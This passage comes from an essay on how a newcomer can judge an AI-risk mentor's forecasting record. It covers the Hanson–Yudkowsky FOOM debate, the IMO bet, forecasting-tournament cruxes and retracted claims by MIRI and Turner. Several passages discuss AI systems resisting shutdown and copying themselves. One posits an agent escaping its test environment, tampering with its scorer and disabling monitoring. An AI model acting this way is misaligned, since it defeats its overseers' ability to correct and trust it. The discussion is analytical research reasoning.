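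One critic had compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a bad high school essay. In reflections posted after the discussion, Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to deal with it and spend years working on the problem. The forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one about AI. This seems to answer the objection about age, at least when the forecast is used as evidence that he habitually makes dramatic and confident predictions. The forecast is weak evidence about whether his later arguments are sound.

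Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky hard for predictions the year before, but he defended him in a comment on the review, writing that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He argued that others have cleaner records mostly because they have never made big claims. He also thought that Garfinkel's method rewards people who say little, or who report a cautious blend of everyone's opinions instead of their own. In his view, if newcomers defer to those people, who are deferring to others, original thinkers will lose their influence because of a few selected examples.

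Garfinkel answered that Ngo was conflating how innovative a thinker is with how much weight their probabilities deserve. He didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said people also need to know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 per cent. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought that deferring to someone on such large questions is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities rarely change a decision.

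Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave an example in which they do. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, then work to prevent extinction from engineered pandemics can make a difference in only one case out of 10,000. If the figure is 50 per cent, that work keeps half its value. The newcomer faces a smaller version of this choice. A mentor with original ideas and a poor record of estimating probabilities might still choose excellent problems for a year's project, but the newcomer shouldn't give up another career because of that mentor's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

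Garfinkel later changed his mind about parts of the review. In his reflections, he accepted that he had given too little support for his main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He said he should have either defended it properly or offered the examples only as some evidence, and that he might have left out the example about agents that trade their money away. He had found his examples years earlier while reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, which gave him the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He first meant to present the examples as those guiding beliefs. When he realised he couldn't defend that description, he dropped the claim that they were representative instead of doing a full count.

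Garfinkel still thinks the record shows a bias towards dramatic predictions, and that having an idea first doesn't make someone the best judge of it. For example, the physicist who first proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would not necessarily be the best person to ask today whether it is true. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to a pioneer, all else being equal.

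### Grading both sides of a debate

In late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again in person in June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI was likely to "go FOOM", meaning to improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, but Hanson expected many AI systems and their owners to advance together because they would share knowledge and improvements through the economy. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

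*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, grades the debate between the two men. 1a3orn restricted the review to one document, which left less room for picking good or bad examples and also gave a rival to compare with Yudkowsky. The review covers only claims on which strong evidence had arrived, and mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. 1a3orn graded each claim by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened, and found five claims fairly easy to grade.

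| Claim, as Yudkowsky would put it | Who was closer | 1a3orn's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Language models do far more without using Cyc |
| AI will arrive before computer copies of whole human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI has advanced and brain copies have not, but both men were very unsure of the dates |
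| AI systems won't easily exchange what they have learnt | Hanson | Engineers now reuse and combine parts of trained networks |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson | A better network design helps with speech, images and text alike |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on enormous growth in computing power |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, though one could defend anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how one weights the topics.

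Readers disagreed with some of the grades. One thought Yudkowsky was right about exchanging knowledge, because engineers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything from old ones. Another thought that two language models could hardly share their internal knowledge at all. A third cited experiments in which researchers had merged models by averaging their internal numbers, but accepted that this works only if the models share a starting point and their early training. Hanson wins three to two on a simple count of the five claims, but changing this one grade would put Yudkowsky ahead, so the count can't settle who was the better forecaster. The grade is also from 2023, when 1a3orn could still say that no AI system was enough of an agent to exchange knowledge by itself, and there is more evidence to consider now.

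The claim about computing power was stronger, though still open to dispute. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. One reader asked whether today's chips or today's research papers would have helped researchers more if sent back to 2008, and thought the papers would have. Another pointed out that a modern language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that such a model is much worse than the large ones and can't keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had meant a mind that learns and matches a human.

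Strictly, Yudkowsky's estimate was about what is possible, and nobody has shown that what he described is impossible. But he had also said he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware, and anyone who planned on that basis in 2008 would have been badly surprised. The newcomer should record these as two separate claims. Otherwise, when someone objects to the expectation, a defender can reply that the possibility is still open.

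1a3orn gave neither man a win on two further topics because they were too unclear. One was how much AI systems would need the knowledge people have built up over centuries, and the other was whether simple designs would work well across many fields. On the second, 1a3orn sided with Hanson if the dispute was about whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones, and with Yudkowsky if it was about how simple the design could be, but thought neither man had made clear which it was.

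Whether Hanson was right about AI depends on how broadly his claim is stated. He was right that AI systems would need a great deal of knowledge, since large language models learn from a significant share of everything people have written. But he was wrong about how they would get it, because the project he praised was Cyc, whose staff typed in facts by hand. One reader even thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't possibly work. Because a grader can favor or penalize a mentor by choosing which version of a claim to judge, the newcomer needs to copy out the mentor's exact words and write the grading rule before scoring them.

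1a3orn also drew a lesson about method. Hanson derived his claims about shared designs and shared improvements from economics, which people had already used to make successful predictions in other industries. Yudkowsky based his view of computing power on his reading of human evolution, a retrodiction as described in the previous section, and that view mostly turned out wrong. This supports Ngo's worry about theories that fit only what people already know, but the evidence comes from one debate with a handful of claims, several of them closely related.

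### A sound argument about the wrong subject

Yudkowsky agrees that deep learning surprised him. When he and Ngo discussed the debate in 2021, Ngo suggested that recursive self-improvement was a powerful idea that had become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky thought his argument about self-improvement had been fine, but that engineers had first got powerful systems by applying thousands of specialised chips to the problem, without needing an AI that rewrites itself.

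Yudkowsky compared this to a company whose founders worry about serving a million users and then fail because they can't hire enough programmers to build the product, even though their ideas about serving a million users may have been good. He also blamed the setting, saying that the audience took Hanson's arguments for slower progress very seriously, so he put his effort into his strongest reply and overlooked the duller ways Hanson might be wrong.

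In this account, deep learning counts against Hanson because AI advanced quickly without self-improvement, but in 1a3orn's review it counts in his favour because the advance depended on computing power and data. Both views are reasonable, since the first concerns the speed of progress and the second its source. If a newcomer asks only whether deep learning proved someone right, the answer will depend on which claim the speaker has in mind.

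Ngo answered that an argument about the future always assumes that nothing else will make its subject less relevant. If that assumption is false, an argument that is right about its subject is still wrong about the future. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had since learnt to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo then said that Yudkowsky's current argument, that highly capable AI will single-mindedly pursue outcomes and so lead to extinction, needs the same kind of assumption, and that another surprise as large as deep learning would make the argument harder to believe.

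Yudkowsky replied that he already allowed for surprises in general, and asked why anyone should expect one at that particular point. He also said people had misread his old argument, which was that self-improvement could take AI much further once it was advanced enough, not that it was how AI would reach human level. He thought nobody had falsified that argument.

The debate supports him on this. In the basement scenario, self-improvement begins only after the team has built an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. But he also expected a small team with a few insights to get that far, and deep learning showed that this expectation was wrong. His conditional claim about what a sufficiently advanced AI would do remains untested. If the newcomer's mentor explains an old mistaken prediction in the same way, the newcomer can ask which similar premise the mentor's present argument needs and why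 that premise is more likely to hold this time.

### The Olympiad bet and other near-term tests

Bets avoid most of these problems of interpretation, but they are rare. Yudkowsky made one with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother AI progress than he did. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the conditions of an existing challenge for AI developers (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano gave this 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

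In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold medal results. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI staff said their model had worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. A play-money prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, closed that December. A reader of Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

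Even these terms needed clarifying. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would include an AI built after that year's contest. Traders on the market argued over whether a new model could win by solving the previous year's problems, until Christiano ruled that only an AI built before the 2025 contest would now count.

Yudkowsky won, and his win is worth exactly as much as the two probabilities allow:

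likelihood ratio = 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2.

Someone who trusted both men equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's side 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.91, and his side would have fallen only to 48 per cent. Christiano described the win as one "bit" of credit, which is a doubling of the odds, and said a larger portfolio of bets would be better. Even if 16 per cent were exactly the right figure each time and Christiano always said 8, Yudkowsky would gain only about 0.05 bits per bet on average, and would need about 67 independent bets to reach odds of ten to one.

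The result may not bear on either framework at all. Christiano wrote in advance that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, or with whether progress is smooth in areas where many people are working. Still, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He said he would update somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

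Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the medal-winning systems had solved easy and medium problems, which AI could already solve, though less reliably, and had failed on that year's one very hard problem. With a different mix of problems, they might have missed the medal without being any less capable.

The replies to Christiano's post are another reason for caution. One person thought most people who work in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and go higher than 16 per cent. Another gave 30 per cent and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition. That estimate did better than Yudkowsky's by a factor of 0.30 ÷ 0.16, or about 1.9, which is nearly the factor by which his beat Christiano's. If someone with no stated theory can do that, the bet is very weak evidence about theories of agency, and it mainly shows that Christiano's estimate for this one contest was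 low.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better test. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end was close. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found none that they clearly disagreed about and could resolve in time.

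A larger study ran into a similar difficulty. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, a mix of superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and experts in particular risks, to estimate dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These covered subjects such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

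Equal scores give no reason to prefer either group where they disagree about the long run. Even if one group had clearly won, that would mainly have shown it was better at three-year questions about topics such as benchmarks and energy. The same limit applies to the mentor's old claims about deep learning. A good score on those claims is strong evidence about the mentor's view of future systems only if the claims and the view came from the same part of the framework, which is why the newcomer marked the claims before grading them.

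### Claims of vindication

Theorists also grade themselves, usually after a striking event. 1a3orn searched 700 pages for clear predictions, then recommended ignoring most people who claim a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. When a theorist does point to one, the newcomer can check whether the theorist made it before the event and whether people with rival views expected the same thing.

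In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learnt to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's, because the program had done without centuries of human knowledge. He had argued in their debate that the right design could make up for a lack of such knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools making quick progress without it, so the event was very weak evidence against him. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky some credit for AlphaGo Zero, but pointed out that the most general AI systems since then have learnt from vast amounts of human writing.

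Another of Yudkowsky's claims did worse. He told Ngo in 2021 that Hanson had not expected something like the language model GPT-3 to exist. He recalled arguing in the debate that people can design cars although no part of the brain evolved for designing cars, so a single general design could cover many skills. 1a3orn searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would be able to work across many fields, but he had not clearly predicted that a simple design would be enough. He may have made the argument elsewhere, but a grader can't count it until someone finds it.

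In a later session, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions, around 2008 to 2015, of what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind". He added that he didn't think his model of the future was supposed to yield such predictions, apart from rare flashes of predictability. His frank answer makes it harder to present the behaviour of today's systems as a success for his theory. Someone could still derive that behaviour from the theory now, but only as a retrodiction.

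Suppose the newcomer's mentor says in 2026 that an incident with an AI agent has vindicated the framework. The agent escaped its test environment and tampered with the program scoring it. As proof, the mentor points to a passage from 2016 about capable AI systems resisting correction by their developers. The newcomer should first compare the passage with the incident. Tampering with a score is different from resisting correction, so the passage supports the mentor's claim only if the mentor explained in 2016 how one would lead to the other.

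The newcomer should then ask a machine learning engineer who rejects the framework whether the incident was surprising. The engineer may well say no, because training rewards high scores and developers have often seen systems find unintended ways to get them. If such an incident was 90 per cent likely by now under the framework and 75 per cent likely under the engineer's view, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. A newcomer who had given the framework a 20 per cent chance of being right should raise that to 23 per cent.

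A more specific claim could be much stronger evidence. Suppose the mentor had written that agents would disable monitoring even when nothing in their training had rewarded it. If this was 60 per cent likely under the framework and 10 per cent likely on the engineer's view, then seeing it happen would give a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the newcomer's 20 per cent to 60. Somebody would first have to establish that training hadn't rewarded the behaviour, which may require access to the developer's records.

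The mentor could also choose which incident to cite and which old passage to match with it, which weakens the evidence in the same way as having five readings of one theory. The problem is much smaller if the newcomer had already put the passage on their list, and written a rule for grading it, before anyone had heard of the incident.

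## Asking what would change the mentor's mind, and whether anything has

Grading old claims takes time and may leave most of them undecided. The newcomer can also ask what would change the mentor's mind now. Alignment researchers call a belief a crux if reversing it would change a person's conclusion, and many will gladly name theirs if asked. How useful the answer is depends on how the mentor words it.

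### What makes a crux usable

A usable crux is specific enough that the mentor and the newcomer would agree on whether it had come true. They should be able to check it during the apprenticeship or soon after, and the mentor should say in advance which conclusion or plan it would change.

Suppose the newcomer asks what would make the mentor less confident that highly capable AI systems will resist correction. Here are two invented answers.

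A mentor might say they would reconsider if somebody found a convincing way to make a powerful AI accept correction. This answer is weak, though it sounds open-minded, because the mentor decides what counts as convincing, sets no date, and promises only to reconsider, which they could do without changing their mind.

In the strong answer, the mentor is 80 per cent confident and knows of a group that is training AI agents on tasks lasting several days. By next summer, the group will have interrupted these agents 1,000 times in situations unlike those in their training. The mentor gives a 25 per cent chance that the agents will delay or undo fewer than ten of these interruptions. If that happens, the mentor will lower their confidence to 60 per cent and move the student from the open problem about idealised agents to another project.

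The numbers let the newcomer check whether the mentor has thought the answer through. Before a result arrives, a person's confidence should equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

confidence now = *P*(crux) × (confidence if it comes true) + (1 − *P*(crux)) × (confidence if it does not).

Here 80 = 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × *x*, so *x* is about 87. The mentor's confidence should therefore rise to about 87 per cent if the agents resist ten times or more. A mentor who expects to stay at 80 per cent in that case, because resistance was likely anyway, has at least one of the other numbers wrong.

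We can use the same figures to measure how much the crux matters. The mentor's confidence has a 25 per cent chance of falling by 20 points and a 75 per cent chance of rising by nearly 7, so the average shift in either direction is 10 points. If the mentor had instead named a spectacular event that had a 1 per cent chance of happening and would reduce their confidence to 10 per cent, the average shift would be only 1.4 points, because the event is so unlikely.

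### How much a near-term crux can settle

After its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the more informative kind of crux. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI spent April and May 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed.

Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The other 11 formed the concerned group, made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10 per cent.

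The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The organisers asked each pair to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions for ten-minute estimates, then developed the most promising into four stricter questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

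One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if such a group found this, and the concerned group would worry less if none did. A typical pair, one from each group, differed by 22.7 percentage points on the risk of catastrophe, and learning the answer would on average narrow that gap by about 5 per cent, to about 21.5 points.

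Eight weeks of discussion also changed the estimates little. The median sceptic moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to policy responses to AI, such as the prospect of regulation. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

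The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that when people disagree this much, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if there were one, they would already disagree less. Much of the disagreement also concerned events long after 2030. The median concerned participant said AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

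A newcomer therefore can't count on a result during a one-year apprenticeship to show whether the mentor or the critics are right about future AI. The participants had professional help in finding cruxes, and about seven years for the cruxes to resolve. Even a surprising result may not show which side is right. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

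The 5 per cent figure comes from a small group's guesses about what they would believe in 2030, and it concerns the gap between two people. A crux can matter more to one person's estimate than to that gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and would lower it to 6.2 per cent if an event with a 20 per cent chance happened, or raise it to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was about this informative or more so.

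The study also concerned a very large conclusion. The question of whether an open problem deserves another year of work is much narrower, and a counterexample might answer it within months. The newcomer will probably learn more by asking for cruxes about the project than about the fate of humanity.

Asking one of the mentor's critics the same questions is also worthwhile. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A result that changes the mentor's mind may therefore not change the critic's.

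Even professionals can word a requirement ambiguously. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement couldn't tell how hard one of the requirements was meant to be. It might have meant only that if somebody switches off one copy of an AI, the others start new ones, or that the AI can break into secured private computing clusters. The newcomer and the mentor can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing down, before a result comes in, the least impressive result that would still count.

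Sometimes the disagreement is about what kind of argument to trust. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. One reader suggested that the concerned group's position requires such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter who has to make them, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough. A third asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects or only on AI. The newcomer can raise this with the mentor by asking for an example of a many-step argument the mentor rejects about the future of another field, and exactly where it fails.

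Most people won't produce a good crux on the spot. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI and existential risk, to find informative questions. It reported initial evidence that structured interviews can produce better questions than the usual methods. A newcomer could spend an hour writing out the mentor's argument step by step, asking at each step what observation in the next year would weaken it.

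### What MIRI and Turner took back

A mentor may say what would change their mind and then not change it when that happens, so the newcomer should also find out whether the mentor has ever publicly changed position. For each reversal, it helps to write down the original claim, what prompted the change, and what the mentor withdrew and kept.

In 2017, MIRI began a research programme that it hoped would lead to AI systems people could understand and direct. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and the trained networks are hard to interpret. In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start. He reported that none of his colleagues expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it might eventually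 lead to a way to attack every basic alignment problem. He admitted that practical demonstrations gave the work only weak support for now, and that most outsiders would probably see no practical use in it. A year later, MIRI was still excited about its research directions and expected to add about ten researchers to its team of 20 by the end of 2021.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* announced a change in strategy. Soares, the institute's executive director, said the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't mention any particular result that had refuted it. Part of the reason was that progress was too slow, given how soon he thought human-level general AI might arrive.

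MIRI stopped treating the project as its main effort, and some staff left. Others tried to rescue the research or moved on to different experiments. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory, and MIRI's research leaders remained as pessimistic as before about most approaches being pursued elsewhere.

This was a frank admission, but an outsider can't learn much from it about the theory. Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the theory was flawed. Only the last would count directly against the theory, and MIRI had kept the technical details private. An outsider can learn more from the admission about how well the leaders judged research prospects. In November 2018 they didn't expect the work to end soon, and about two years later they gave it up as their main effort. A student who had joined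 for this research could have lost the project partway through their training.

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) says that Soares used to predict how much progress the institute would make in different research areas each year, and that his colleague Scott Garrabrant then took over. A mentor can do the same for a student's project, for example by giving a 40 per cent chance of proving a certain theorem by March. Checking ten or 20 such estimates would start to show how well the mentor judges research problems, without waiting for superhuman AI.

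Alex Turner's reversal is easier to learn from because he identified the step that had gone wrong. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power over the environment.

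A toy example shows roughly why. An agent can either let someone switch it off or walk into a room with three exits. Each of the four endings gets a random reward from the same distribution, and delay doesn't reduce the reward. Each ending is then equally likely to be the best one, so for three-quarters of reward functions the agent does best by avoiding being switched off. This holds even if the agent doesn't care about survival, because it can't reach the ending it prefers once it is off.

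In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier post on the subject, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because his view of reward had changed. In the post, the agent aims to get reward. In practice, reward is a signal that engineers use to adjust a network during training, and the trained network may end up with a different aim or no definite aim. Turner expected the post to harm the intuitions of readers who didn't already understand this.

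He kept the theorem and withdrew the claim that it was applicable. He hadn't given up the whole line of research, since he also pointed readers to follow-up work that no longer relies on optimal policies and treats reward more realistically. His note shows that this argument is a poor reason to think AI systems will seek power, but not that they won't.

Anyone who knows how engineers train neural networks can judge Turner's reason by comparing the theorem's assumptions with that practice. Self-interest doesn't explain his change of mind well, since he was downgrading his own work. Yudkowsky's account of his mistake about recursive self-improvement also describes a sound argument applied to the wrong subject, but he conceded less. A student who had relied on Turner in 2021 for the proof would have lost nothing by 2023, unlike one who had planned a career around its relevance to real AI.

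### Whether people who change their minds are more accurate

Researchers can test whether forecasters who revise their views are more likely to be right, because they can score the revisions, but the results may not apply to a theory mentor. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on forecasting by human judgment comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Forecasters in such a competition soon find out whether a revision helped and can learn to revise better, but a theorist who revises an estimate about systems nobody has built finds out much later, if ever.

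Even so, the mathematics of probability puts a limit on how much a person should expect to change their mind. If someone's current probability is *p* and they handle evidence correctly, then

expected total of all their future squared changes ≤ *p*(1 − *p*).

The limit follows from the averaging rule for cruxes. Each change averages zero beforehand, so the expected squared changes add up to the average of the squared final probability, minus *p*². A probability's square is never larger than the probability itself, and the final probability averages *p*, so the total can't exceed *p* − *p*².

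For a mentor who starts at 90 per cent, the limit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the confidence stated in the mentor's essays falls to 60 per cent, returns to 90, and then does the same again, each of the four changes adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.36, or four times the limit. Someone who handled evidence correctly would move that much at most one time in four. The swings are some evidence that the mentor overreacts to news, though an unusual run of events could also explain them.

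A mentor whose confidence has barely changed may be doing nothing wrong. Suppose that in each of the last five years, the news about AI was 1.05 times as likely if the mentor's theory was true as if it was false. Together, the five years give a likelihood ratio of about 1.28, which should raise an 80 per cent belief only to about 84. To check whether the mentor is just being stubborn, the newcomer can ask which events of the past five years would have changed the mentor's confidence if they had gone the other way. A mentor who was paying attention should be able to name one or two. If the mentor can't think of any, then either the theory has little to do with current AI or the mentor isn't testing it.

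Full reversals seem to be rare even among researchers with plenty of data. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars, most of them social scientists, who had taken part in 13 projects in which rivals jointly designed a study to test their competing theories. About 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent more than themselves, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough.

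These scholars may have read the results too kindly, but the results may also have been mixed. A neutral arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, and thought the findings hadn't warranted it. All the respondents had finished or nearly finished their projects, so people who expected to lose and dropped out are missing. Still, if rivals with fresh data rarely concede, a newcomer shouldn't hold it strongly against a theory mentor that they have never announced a complete reversal.

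### When an expert changes sides

Sometimes the newcomer hears that someone else has changed their mind, such as a well-known critic who now accepts the mentor's framework. The mentor will probably mention it.

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) argues that a convert's word can deserve more weight than that of an expert who held the same view all along, if the change appears to rest on evidence and the convert shows no sign of bias. One of his examples is the physicist Richard Muller, a former climate change sceptic who came to accept that the world is warming and that humans are the main cause. An obvious reason to give Muller's word more weight is that he had to overcome his own objections first.

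Bennington also discusses Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has claimed that a piece of an alien spacecraft may be orbiting Jupiter. Loeb risks his reputation by defending this claim, which might suggest he has good evidence. But someone who enjoys attention might take the same risk with much weaker evidence, and Bennington thinks signs of that motive would undercut Loeb's testimony. The newcomer therefore has to consider both what the expert lost and what the expert gained by changing their mind.

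A critic's conversion to the mentor's framework is weaker evidence if the critic might have converted just to follow admired colleagues. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the evidence has a 20 per cent chance of persuading a critic if the framework is right and a 5 per cent chance if it is wrong. The critic's conversion then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If there is also a separate 20 per cent chance that the critic would follow colleagues whatever the evidence, the chances of conversion rise to 36 and 24 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A second critic who converts only because the first one did adds no further evidence.

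Theorists in a small field may change their minds to follow fashion. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think participants mainly expected trusted colleagues to have good reasons for any change, but they couldn't rule out a wish to fit in. The newcomer can check what happened before a theorist changed position. If the change came shortly after a new experiment, and the theorist can explain which assumption it undermined, evidence is a plausible cause. If it came after several prominent people had changed position, and the theorist gives only general reasons, fashion is at least as likely a cause as evidence.

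The newcomer should also count conversions in both directions, since the mentor and the critics will each remember the people who came over to their own side. If one critic has accepted the framework and one former student has left it, the newcomer's view should stay about the same, unless one of the two had better reasons for switching.

A mentor who was 95 per cent sure of a claim and then abandoned it has shown that they can change their mind. If the new view is right, they have also shown that their earlier confidence was misplaced. Both facts belong in the mentor's record, because otherwise a mentor who is often confidently wrong but always admits it would look better than one who was careful from the start.

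Among people who admire admissions of error, a mentor can also gain credit for mistakes that are easy to admit, such as an error from 20 years ago or one in a side project. MIRI wrote in January 2024 that it should simply drop any old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. Nearly everyone would agree with that, so the statement is much weaker evidence that MIRI changes its mind than its decision in 2020 to take its leaders off the project they had been most excited about.

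The newcomer can test an admission by looking at what the mentor did afterwards. Turner put his warning on the post itself, where anyone about to read the old argument would see it. If the newcomer's mentor disowned an assumption in an interview but still gives new students the essay that depends on it, the admission has changed very little. The newcomer can ask the mentor which of their own published claims new students should no longer rely on, and then ask a recent student whether anyone had warned them about those claims.

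## Reading how the mentor has answered serious critics

Even a mentor who has never announced a change of mind has probably answered critics in comment threads, follow-up essays or recorded debates. The newcomer can read several of these exchanges in two weeks. How much the newcomer learns from them depends on whether they follow the arguments or only notice how well each side performs.

Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect argumentative justification. A listener has direct justification when they have good reason to accept an argument's premises and can see that the premises support the conclusion. A listener has indirect justification when they can't judge the premises but infer from how two experts argue that one knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

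Goldman bases this inference mainly on what he calls dialectical superiority. Suppose the mentor offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence from a critic, while the critic never rebuts the mentor's. A novice who can't tell whether any of the rebuttals is sound may still take this pattern as an inconclusive sign that the mentor knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign. They may come from long thought about the objection, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

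In writing, a confident tone and vivid examples can have the same effect as a smooth delivery. Someone who has defended one framework for 15 years will have a reply ready for almost any objection. Goldman's pattern also has a weakness, because a theorist can appear to rebut an objection by answering a slightly different one. A complete novice won't notice this, but a junior researcher with a mathematics degree often will, because it takes less expertise to see that a reply concerns a different claim than to decide whether either claim is true.

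### Marking a reply, objection by objection

The newcomer should look for the strongest critique by someone who understood the framework. A critic who has restated the framework in terms its defenders accept, or has done technical work within it, probably understands it. It also helps to ask the mentor and a few critics which critique they take most seriously.

Before reading the mentor's reply, the newcomer lists the critique's separate objections, each in a sentence. A fluent reply tends to rearrange the dispute around the points its writer finds easiest, and a reader without a list may not miss the others. The newcomer then gives each objection one of four marks:

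- answered, if the reply gives a reason to think the objection is false or doesn't matter
- conceded, if the mentor accepts it
- reinterpreted, if the mentor defends a different claim from the one under attack
- ignored.

A mentor's answer to a critic may be wrong, so the newcomer still has to judge it directly where possible. Reinterpreting a claim after criticism can be honest, since people often state things too strongly at first. But the newcomer should write down the new claim and check whether the mentor's other conclusions still follow from it.

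Next, the newcomer checks whether the mentor's later writing on the subject reflects the concessions. Finally, the newcomer asks the critic which objections they would now drop. This works better than asking whether the reply met the point, because critics have an interest in saying no.

### The coherence argument

A long public dispute about expected utility gives the procedure a good trial. Ngo had asked what the theory predicted, whereas the critics here ask whether a well-known argument for applying it to AI works at all. The argument goes like this:

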